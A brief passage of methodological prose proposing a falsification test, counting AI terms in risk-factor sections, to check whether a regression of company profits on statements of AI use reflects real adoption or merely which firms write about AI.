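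A more demanding comparison would include a measure that should not predict profits, such as a count of AI terms in the risk factors alone. If that count predicts profits about as well as statements of current use do in the same regression, the regression is probably picking up which companies write about AI rather than which ones use it.
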